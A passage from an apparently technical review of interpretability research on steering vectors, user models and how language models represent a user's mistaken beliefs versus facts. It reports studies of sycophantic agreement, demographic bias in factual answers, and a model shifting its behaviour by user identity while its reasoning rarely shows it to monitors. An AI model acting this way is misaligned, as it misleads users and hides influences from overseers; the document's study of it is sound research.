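They tested the estimate on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, and most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. In a more persuasive test, they added the vector for male-to-female after contexts such as "Long live the", which raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Later papers have adopted the framework, including *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies it to pairs of languages, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

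The orthogonality itself is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a follow-up paper's analysis, which applied the same inner product to Gemma-2B. Words for joy came out nearly orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories containing items like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" also came out nearly orthogonal, and the pattern persisted when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. Dividing by the covariance pushes token vectors apart regardless of what the tokens mean. A reader commented that the plots had used the same words to define an axis and to test it, in which case the original test could hardly have failed.

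In Park and colleagues' results, related concepts, such as the language pairs, had clearly non-zero products. Part of this may come from the arithmetic, because French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract French words. Even if the vectors for three words were completely unrelated, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5.

A person can believe any claim, true or false, so belief and truth can vary freely, and a causal inner product must make their directions orthogonal by definition. Their orthogonality would therefore not be a discovery about the model, but it would be one if an edit changed the belief the model attributes to the user without changing its factual answers. It's also unclear how to build the belief direction, because the method needs pairs of single words that differ in one concept, and no two words differ only in whether the user thinks Sydney is the capital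 of Australia.

### The angle expected by chance

In the residual stream, where ordinary cosines do have fixed values, researchers can calculate how close to zero chance alone would put them. Take two random directions in d dimensions and choose the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the second direction's first coordinate, provided both have length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

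1/√d = 1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

for a model with 4,096 dimensions. This corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees, and about 95% of random pairs are between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.01 between a user direction and a fact direction would therefore be unremarkable. A cosine of 0.1 is still an angle of 84 degrees, which many people would call nearly orthogonal, but it is more than six times the typical chance value and suggests some overlap.

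This baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the activations in a study varied evenly along only 60 dimensions, chance cosines would typically be about 0.13. Researchers can get a better baseline by repeatedly shuffling the labels, recomputing the directions and recording the cosines. The measured cosines between directions for opinion and for correctness need to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

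Some overlap may also be useful to the model, so a non-zero cosine isn't necessarily a fault. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models use alignment between features to represent how they are related and to share information. Overlap between the directions for doctors and medical topics, for example, might help a model apply what it has learned about one to the other.

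### Different vectors with similar effects

We could ignore angles and define the user direction by what it does: whatever vector makes the model treat someone as a doctor. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one such vector. For a small steering strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

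change in scores ≈ α J(x) v

where v is the steering vector and J(x) is a matrix recording how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation for prompt x. If some vector n satisfies J(x)n = 0, then adding v + n has the same effect as adding v. Such vectors form the *null space* of J(x). If later layers ignored the third of three numbers, for example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would steer the model identically.

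They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random vector orthogonal to it, and used classifiers to compare the resulting text with text steered by v alone. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treated the texts as equivalent if d was below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

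They also compared v with a second vector, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects on the traits differed by a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, d was 0.19.

#### The null space has to be the same for every prompt

The sensitivity matrix J(x) changes with the prompt, so n has to be in its null space for every prompt. Suppose v has three components, and the outputs depend only on the first and second for one prompt and only on the first and third for another. Each prompt's null space contains nonzero vectors, but the two null spaces share none, so the two prompts together determine v completely.

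RMSNorm gives each prompt a null direction at the end of the network, because lengthening the final activation doesn't change its normalized version. That direction is the activation itself, so it is different for each prompt. LayerNorm creates a null direction that all prompts share, because it subtracts the average, which cancels any amount added equally to every number in an activation. But this is only one dimension out of thousands, and Llama and Qwen don't use LayerNorm.

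Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge the requirement in an appendix. They argue that the null spaces overlap because all prompts use the same small set of dimensions. However, they measured how activations varied across 200 prompts, not J(x), and counted the dimensions with little variation as null. Since 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null no matter what later layers did with them. A dimension that barely varies in ordinary use could still have a large effect when a researcher shifts activations along it.

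#### The size of the added vector

The main test added a vector of length 1 to v, but the paper doesn't give v's length. If v had length 10, the addition would have turned it by less than 6 degrees, and similar effects would be unsurprising. The result would be much more interesting if v had length 1, because the addition would then have turned it by 45 degrees.

A separate test made the added vectors as long as v and measured the output scores directly. Adding one on top of v moved the scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as v had, with Qwen's ratio at least 0.85 for every trait. Vectors in the null space would barely have moved the scores.

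Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize another comparison, in which adding the orthogonal vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another. If these two changes have equally large and unrelated effects, their combined effect is √2 times as large as either, so the ratio would be 0.71 even if there were no null space. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, mostly because v had a larger effect than the random vectors did.

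The classifiers probably missed these changes because each one scored a single trait. A random vector can change many things about a reply without making it consistently more or less formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a similar explanation. So their result supports the narrower conclusion that a score for one trait can't identify a unique steering vector.

The cosine of −0.54 is also less striking because the direction of greatest variation has no natural sign. The method could equally have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. In the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so the two vectors could have similar effects with one choice of sign and opposite effects with the other, unless neither changed sentiment much.

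#### More prompts and more measurements

A vector is undetectable only if it is in the null space for every prompt tested, so each new prompt can shrink the set of undetectable vectors but never enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that no amount of data can reveal a component that doesn't affect the outputs for any prompt, but how many such components exist is an empirical question. One could answer it by computing J(x) for many varied prompts, stacking the matrices and checking which directions have almost no effect in any of them.

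Their own results suggest that the choice of prompts and traits matters. When they varied the topic and genre of the prompts, most differences stayed small, but Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d divides the difference by the spread of the scores, so noise would ordinarily make it smaller.

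The most useful extra measurement for a user direction is whether it changes answers that shouldn't depend on the user. Suppose one vector makes a model treat its user as a doctor, and a second vector is the first plus a random vector of the same length. Both might make replies equally technical. Asking the model for the capital of Australia, the boiling point of water and a few hundred similar facts could show that only the first leaves its answers unchanged. Several vectors might still pass this test, but they would be interchangeable for changing the model's picture of its user without changing those answers.

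## Whether a user's mistaken belief is stored apart from the facts

When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model may still be able to answer correctly that it is Canberra. Researchers have tested whether they can read and edit these two answers separately in the model. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a model switches away from a right answer because the user has stated a wrong one, but some comes from stories about mistaken characters.

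### Characters who are wrong

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains.

| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
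|---|---|---|
| "Almond milk" | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
| "Oat milk" | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Across the four cells, whether a statement is true does not predict whether Noor believes it. The researchers trained linear probes on the outputs of individual *attention heads* in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The attention part of each layer is made up of many such heads working in parallel. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy.

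Word counts can't explain that second result. The word "almond" is evidence for the belief if Noor sees the swap and against it if she doesn't, so no fixed weight on the word would work. The facts were easier to probe for, because a head that only checked whether the statement named the last milk in the story would also have done well.

The belief and the fact could be read separately in those heads, but the edit that improved Mistral's answers about mistaken beliefs targeted both at once. Without editing, Mistral answered 95% of questions about Noor's belief correctly when the belief was true, but 33% when it was false, usually because it gave the fact instead. Steering towards "Noor believes this" didn't help (30%). Zhu and colleagues then trained a probe on all four combinations of belief and fact, and steered towards "Noor believes this and it is false". Accuracy rose to 66% on mistaken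 beliefs but fell to 85% on correct ones.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from such a story to an answer. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. In one story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another, with different drinks, the right answer is tea, which is mentioned first. The researchers copied the final token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story.

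In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the activation after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the activation already contained the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that depth the activation apparently contained something like "the first drink", and later layers looked up which drink that was in the current story. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The model had a reference to a word in the story, not a separate copy of what the character believed. The same word also recorded what was in the container.

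These tests used 80 stories whose questions the model answered correctly. A character who misses something in these stories is ignorant rather than mistaken, so the right answer is "unknown". The paper reports that the mechanism also appears in Zhu and colleagues' stories, where characters hold false beliefs. In both sets the story supplies the facts, whereas in the Sydney case the text contains only the user's belief, and the right answer has to come from what the model learned in training.

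### When a model gives up the right answer

*Sycophantic agreement* means giving up a correct answer to match an opinion the user has stated. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. When the user claimed to believe a wrong option, seven models chose that option 64% of the time on average (range 47% to 95%). The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, so the figures overstate sycophantic agreement as defined here.

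The researchers used the *logit lens* to find where in the model the user's answer takes over. This method applies the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, which gives every possible answer a score at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neither answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers, whether or not the user gave an opinion. The scores separated between layers 16 and 19, in favor of the right answer when the user gave no opinion and the user's answer when they did.

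The model never strongly favored the right answer and then switched away from it. The user's opinion seems to keep the model from settling on the right answer at all, so the word "overridden" in the title is a little misleading.

Wang and colleagues describe a second stage, at around layer 23, where the output probabilities with and without the opinion diverge sharply. They interpret this as a deeper change in the model's representations. But they also measured this stage with the logit lens, which detects only information that already has the form of an output, so the opinion could have entered much earlier in another form. Their patching experiment can't show when it entered. Exchanging activations between the two kinds of prompt changed how often Llama agreed, in both directions, but they exchanged them at layer 32, the last layer, where the activation already determines the answer.

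### Where the opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the user's opinion at a stage before the model turns it into an answer. (This is a different Chen from the one who worked on the dashboard.) They kept only science questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly when the user stated a wrong answer. In their example, the right answer is helium, labelled D, and the user prefers hydrogen, labelled B.

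| Prompt | What it contains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and four options | D, helium |
| Opinion | The same, plus the user's belief that the answer is B | B, hydrogen |
| Label swap | No opinion, but helium is now B and hydrogen is D | B, helium |

The label swap is the control. Any part of the model that helps produce the letter B instead of D will look important when researchers compare the plain prompt with the opinion prompt, even if it has nothing to do with opinions. Swapping the labels causes the same change of letter without an opinion. Parts that matter in both comparisons belong to ordinary question answering, and parts that matter only with an opinion present are more likely to be processing that opinion.

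The researchers copied the final token's activation from the plain prompt into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer recovered:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Here Δ is the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new one, and the target is the prompt that receives the copy. Suppose D scores 4 higher than B in the plain prompt, 2 lower when the user states an opinion, and 1 higher after the patch. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A patch at a very early layer has no effect, because later layers can still copy the opinion from the user's sentence. Patching starts to work at the layer where the opinion has already reached the patched position.

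In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovery from the label swap stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, while recovery from the opinion began around layer 12. So the user's opinion reaches the final token about five layers before the model retrieves an answer. Between those layers, all four options are still close to chance under the logit lens.

Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time and found two groups. *Opinion heads* are before layer 17 and matter only when the prompt includes an opinion. *Answer retrieval heads* are at layer 17 or later and matter in both comparisons. Probes on the opinion heads could identify which wrong answer the user had stated but were poor at identifying the right answer. Probes on the retrieval heads identified the answer the model was about to give, which was the right answer for the plain prompt and the user's answer for the opinion prompt.

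The researchers also set the outputs of opinion heads to zero, which is called *ablation*. They used only questions where the model had given in to a wrong opinion, so its accuracy under such opinions started at zero. Ablating a single head raised that accuracy to as much as 44%, and no single ablation lowered accuracy on plain questions by more than 6 points. Ablating a handful of heads together removed most of the agreement with little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that Llama's response to a user's opinion can be edited separately from its knowledge of the facts.

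The pattern was more diffuse in the other two models. The table also shows the results of patching opinion heads with their outputs from the plain prompt, a gentler change that removes only what the opinion added.

| Model | Agreement left after patching opinion heads | Highest accuracy after ablating one head | Largest cost on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44% | 6 points |
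| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16% | 5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 18% | 5 points |

The opinion heads don't seem to contain the user's answer itself. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one and checked whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Copying from retrieval heads had a large effect, about five times that of copying from opinion heads. They conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a reference to whichever answer the user prefers, and that later layers resolve it. Such a reference resembles "the first drink" in the story experiments. A probe at these layers might therefore detect which option the user picked without detecting anything about Sydney.

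Eight of the top ten heads stayed the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. The last case makes simple copying an unlikely explanation.

When the objection was vaguer, such as "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others contained the model's original, correct answer and seemed to be suppressing it. That makes sense, because a user who only expresses doubt hasn't offered a mistaken belief for the model to represent. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied heads linked to this kind of reversal in Gemma-3. These heads attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement, and steering them made reversals less common.

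### Whether the opinion belongs to the user

Opinion heads carry a claim, but they may not carry the information that the user made it. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama, which has had no training as a chatbot. A base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to, so they replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement that the answer was B, and gave the chat version the same wording. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions.

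The bare statement isn't presented as anyone's belief, so the heads may represent "the text says B" rather than "the user believes B". Chat training did increase the early heads' effect. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The strongest retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both models.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reach a similar view from other evidence. Models also revise their answers when an outside source makes a claim, and more so when the claim appears better supported. The components behind deference to users also matter for this more general revision. Shapira and colleagues therefore see sycophancy as ordinary updating that gives a user's assertion too much weight. If they are right, a model may treat a user's mistake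 mainly as evidence about the world, like the remark about the mushroom, and only secondarily as a fact about the user.

Models do respond to whose belief is stated, though. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was 13.6 percentage points higher on average when users stated their own belief than when they reported someone else's. This is close to comparing "I think the capital is Sydney" with "My neighbour thinks the capital is Sydney". Repeating the head-by-head patching on such pairs would show whether the opinion heads distinguish the user's belief from the neighbour's or whether a later part of the model does.

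In the same study, whether users introduced themselves as beginners or as authorities changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, although an expert's claim ought to count for more. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't encode expertise, because activations for the different levels overlapped in a two-dimensional summary of a late layer. This evidence is too weak, since the information could lie in other dimensions or at earlier layers. A model could also represent expertise without using it to answer these questions.

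### A signal that the user is wrong

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user still registers the mistake. In one set of prompts, a user stated a right or wrong answer and asked whether it was correct. Another set contained true and false statements with no user. For each set, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their outputs differed between the right and wrong versions.

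In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15.

Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey interprets these heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong, which helps keep the model from agreeing with the user, and thinks later components have overridden that signal when the model agrees anyway.

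Chen and colleagues object that heads found in this way probably carry truthfulness and not the user's opinion. The user states an opinion in both versions of Pandey's prompt, so comparing them cancels out anything the model does with opinions in general and leaves the difference between right and wrong opinions. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, only one of the prompts contains an opinion.

The objection seems correct, but it does little to weaken Pandey's main claim, which is about a signal of error. It also helps reconcile the two sets of results. Ablating heads that carry the user's answer makes models agree with the user less, while ablating heads that help detect the error made Gemma-2-2B agree more. We would expect this if the opinion and the evidence against it pass partly through different heads, but confirming that explanation would require running both experiments on the same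 model.

Pandey compared the direction for correctness with a direction for "opinion" and found cosines all below 0.14 in absolute value. But the opinions were about taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so we can't infer from this result how the direction for a user's false belief about a capital city relates to the direction for truth. A cosine of 0.14 would also be well above the level typical of random directions.

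*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also compared agreement about facts with agreement about opinions, by learning a representation of one and testing how well it transferred to the other. The two were more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-3-12B, so a separation found in one model may not hold in another.

The ablation result doesn't hold everywhere either. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every mistaken user, and setting its shared heads to zero *lowered* agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect. Pandey attributes this to backup pathways in large models, and points out that removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream did raise that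 model's agreement by 10.5 points.

"Registered but overridden" is also a claim about the cases in which the model gave in, but Pandey's averages cover all the prompts. Gemma-2-2B resisted the user in most of them, so the signal could have come mainly from those. Qwen3-8B offers better support, despite its awkward ablation result. It always agreed with the user, yet a probe trained on the model could still tell wrong opinions from right ones. The same probe also separated false statements from true ones, with a ranking score of about 0.83 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

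### Overridden or replaced

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently. They trained a probe to read the right option from the model's activations, then applied the same probe after adding pressure to choose a wrong one. The pressure came from a single user's assertion in some conditions and from three other language models arguing for the wrong answer in others.

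If pressure only made the right answer harder to detect, the probe's accuracy should fall towards 25%, which is chance with four options. Accuracy well below 25% means the probe is systematically reading a wrong answer.

| Source of pressure | Model gives up the right answer | Probe reads the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One user's assertion | 44% | 35.5% |
| Three models' arguments, in the user's message | 76% | 18.8% |
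| The same arguments, presented as the model's own earlier replies | 98% | 1.5% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo call this substitution. On its face it conflicts with Pandey's account, in which the model keeps a signal of the error.

The probe's training makes the conflict less clear. The model answered every plain question correctly, so the right option was always the one it was about to choose, and the probe could have learned to track either correctness or the model's choice. Mallen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. The accuracies in the table are also from the last layer, where the model's choice should be easiest to read. A probe that only tracked that choice would be right 2% of the time in the bottom row, close to the actual 1.5%. In the top row it would be right 56% of the time, well above the actual 35.5%, so the probe didn't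 track the choice perfectly either.

Labeling the right option separately from the model's choice would help, as it did for Bob's prompts. This would require prompts in which other speakers support right and wrong answers equally often, and in which the model sometimes agrees with a wrong one. If a probe trained on these prompts still failed, that would be much stronger evidence of replacement.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that pressure does weaken the right answer. Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 19, the researchers reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their ordinary values. The probability of the group's answer fell by 21.9 points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. Resetting only the features that pressure had lowered produced most of the fall, while resetting only those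 it had raised had almost no effect. Pressure seems to work mainly by suppressing the features that normally support a good answer, and partly reversing that suppression doesn't restore the answer.

Three of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so we can put their findings in order of depth.

| Layer | Finding | Study |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 | The user's opinion starts to reach the final token | Chen and colleagues |
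| 14–18 | Patching in plain activations increasingly restores the right answer under group pressure | Kumarappan and Mujoo |
| 17 | The model starts to retrieve an answer | Chen and colleagues |
| About 19 | The user's answer becomes dominant in the logit lens | Wang and colleagues |
| 32 | A probe trained on plain questions mostly reads the group's answer | Kumarappan and Mujoo |

These findings agree better than the papers' titles suggest. The user's opinion appears first, the model settles on an answer over the next few layers, and the final token then mostly reflects that answer. "Replaced" fairly describes the final token in late layers, where the model is preparing a single next word, and "overridden" describes evidence that a signal of the error survives somewhere in the activations, so both can be true of the same reply. In a multiple-choice question, the text of the right option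 also stays in the prompt, where the model can still attend to it.

The kind of pressure probably matters as well. Three or four sources that agree are better evidence than one user, so a model might reasonably become less sure of its answer. When the user's message included arguments from four other models, Llama gave in on 80% of questions if the four were unanimous and on 13% if one of them defended the right answer. That looks more like weighing testimony than pleasing a user, even if the model weighs it badly. In such cases the model may have changed its estimate of the facts rather than kept the estimate and ignored it.

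When one user asserts a mistaken belief, the probe's accuracy is 35.5%, which is above chance. The right answer could have been slightly weakened for every question, or intact for some and replaced for others. Sorting the questions by whether the model adopted the user's answer would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

These findings concern models that answer immediately. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning first. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it, then compared how many reached the right answer. A sentence counted as an *anchor*, a point at which the model committed to the user's mistake, if it lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

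In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but switched to the user's answer when it mentioned the village in its fifth sentence. Probes distinguished anchors from sentences that committed a model to the right answer with 74% to 85% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Duszenko also found that agreement built up gradually during the reasoning. "Overridden" is literally correct in the tsunami example, because the model favoured the right answer before it switched. But the switch happened between sentences rather than between layers, so an experiment that examined only the activations before the first written word would have missed it.

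## Whether identity, history and long conversations change what the model represents as true

Models' factual answers vary somewhat with who seems to be asking, even when the user hasn't suggested an answer and the correct one is the same for everyone. A user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives the model an answer to copy, unlike one who only mentions being a teenager or has old chats about Australia. Either the context changes the model's world knowledge, or it changes only how the model uses that knowledge.

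### Factual answers for different users

For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chats from 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each chat before new questions, such as whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor. The right answers didn't depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. The models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, had to answer "yes" or "no", or give a number for questions about pay.

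In some subject areas, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly when the researchers compared Black users with White users, or women with men. Older users got more conservative answers to politically charged factual questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although eligibility did not depend on gender.

The differences were mostly small, though with thousands of chats per question, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400 a year. For yes-or-no questions, a shift of 0.1 in log odds is near the top of the range for gender and ethnicity. It would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%, but a 99% chance only to 99.1%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are used. For medicine and law, Kearney and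 colleagues chose the versions of each question about which the model was least certain.

The chats differed in subject as well as in who wrote them. If older people talked more about politics, for example, the model might have responded to the politics rather than to their age. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier conversation affects factual answers, but weaker evidence that it does so through the user model.

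Changing only the user's identity avoids that problem. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities, each with a name, an email address and a line about the person's work. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and another quarter paired invented names with the same employers. The rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans.

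When the user was one of the well-known AI figures rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded the same piece of work 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had much larger effects. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered that confidence by 5.0 points. Her name also lowered it in 22 of 24 models from six families, significantly in 16. Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of trials in the main experiment, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would rarely have noticed the effect.

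This resembles the case of the novelist who asks a chatbot where she was born. A model's knowledge of a public figure is world knowledge, and it affects the reply here because the model takes the user to be that person. The invented colleagues had smaller effects in the same direction, so recognizing the name seems to add to the effect of the employer.

Most of these tasks required judgments about the model itself or about a piece of work, which have no simple right answer. In pilot tests, the tasks that showed no effect tended to be objective ones on which Claude already scored nearly perfectly. These results and the uncertain questions in Kearney and colleagues' study suggest that identity has the most influence where the model has no firm answer. The rule in *Who's Asking?*, that factual content should stay the same for everyone, is probably easiest to satisfy for settled facts.

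### Steady probes across eighteen identities

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with its activations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct chose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one for questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In each prompt, the user claimed one of 18 identities, such as teenager, Hindu or unemployed. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities.

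The researchers also trained probes on attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. The average accuracy of the ten best heads stayed between 86% and 87% for all the identities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user's identity affects which answer the model expresses but not how it represents the facts. On this view, probes can identify true answers whoever is asking, and designers can reduce the variation in the model's answers by removing irrelevant demographic details from the prompt.

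But the probe's average accuracy could stay the same even if its readings changed on individual questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the probe reads 860 correctly for a teenager and 860 for someone with a PhD. The 140 errors could be on the same questions both times, or on entirely different ones, in which case 280 readings changed while the average stayed at 86%. A 3.8-point difference in the model's accuracy needs only 38 answers to change. The probe could have become wrong on those 38 questions and right on 38 others, leaving its average unchanged. To check, researchers could test the probe on only the questions that the model gets right for one identity and wrong for another.

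Averaging over ten heads also makes the probes look steadier than the answers, which are a single measurement. Relative to the mean, accuracy varied across identities by 0.33% for the probes and 1.12% for the answers, which is 3.4 times as much. Averaging ten unrelated measurements shrinks their random variation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Heads in the same model are surely not unrelated, so the real reduction is smaller, but it may still explain part of the difference.

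The wording of the answers could also contribute to the stability. It is the same for every identity, so a probe that had learned how true answers tend to be phrased would be as stable as one that detected the model's knowledge. A word-count baseline like the one Garg used for user traits would show how much of the 86% the wording explains.

Even so, the conclusion is plausible for one-line identities. It fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that the truth was still readable when their models answered wrongly for Bob. The probes rule out a general loss of factual information, but a 3.8-point difference in answers could occur without such a loss.

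### Errors that come with a user's history

Many chatbots now store past conversations and add parts of them to new prompts. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied the factual errors this can cause. They define a *personalization-induced hallucination* as a case where the model is wrong with the user's history and right without it. If x is the question, u the history and y* the correct answer, this means

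argmax P(y | x, u) ≠ y*  and  argmax P(y | x) = y*

where argmax picks out the model's most probable answer. They describe the history's effect on an activation as a shift:

v = h(x, u) − h(x)

They attribute the errors to *entanglement*. They argue that v isn't orthogonal to the direction for facts, so adding the history also moves the model's representation of the facts.

The PFQABench benchmark covers 500 users with long chat histories. Each user has one question that requires the history and one general factual question that doesn't. The researchers searched for factual questions that resembled the user's past chats but couldn't be answered from them, which makes the history as misleading as possible. When they retrieved relevant chats and added them to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 8.8% of the factual questions correctly. Accuracy also fell as they included more of the history.

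That figure partly reflects the prompt's instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which is impossible for these questions. A model that replied that the chats didn't contain the answer would be following the instruction but would be marked wrong. A fairer prompt would instruct the model to use the history only where it helps. The test could also include a comparison using a stranger's chats of the same length and on the same topics. If those lowered accuracy as much, the cause would be distraction rather than anything about this user.

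#### Comparing activations for different answers

The main evidence for entanglement comes from comparing replies to the same question with and without the user's history. Sun and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each reply and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. The similarity was lower when the personalized reply was a hallucination than when it was correct.

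But that would happen even if what the model represents as true had not changed. By definition, a hallucinated reply gives a different answer from the reply without the history, whereas two correct replies give the same answer. If one reply names Sydney and the other Canberra, the model is processing different words, which is enough to make its activations differ.

Another of their analyses avoids this by using the same answer text in both conditions and measuring how probable the correct answer's tokens are at each layer. The history makes them less probable from the middle or later layers onwards. The researchers chose these examples because the history spoiled the answer, so the probability had to drop by the last layer. The depth at which the drop appears is still informative, but this method, like the logit lens, detects only information that already has the form of an output.

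The claim about orthogonality requires measuring the angle between v and a truth direction, and neither analysis does this. A long history also changes the prompt's length, subject and instructions, so v contains much more than a picture of the user. Some overlap between v and a truth direction would mean little unless it were compared with the overlap expected by chance.

#### Simulated learners

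Sun and colleagues also tested whether such errors could mislead people who use chatbots to learn. Small language models played pupils, and larger ones taught them facts that the pupils had got wrong on their own. Pupils whose teachers used a chat history did worse in a final test, by 10.5% on average.

But the two groups of teachers had different instructions. The ordinary teachers had to explain each answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teachers had to answer concisely from the chat history. A short answer is probably worse for a confused pupil whether or not the teacher's knowledge has changed, so the experiment doesn't show that personalization caused the drop.

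#### Correcting the activations

The proposed correction, called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, has three steps:

1. Find the layer where adding the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. Train a probe at that layer to distinguish cases where the history spoiled a factual answer from cases where it made a personal question answerable. The probe gives a probability p that the history is doing harm.
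3. Use p to decide how to change the activation.

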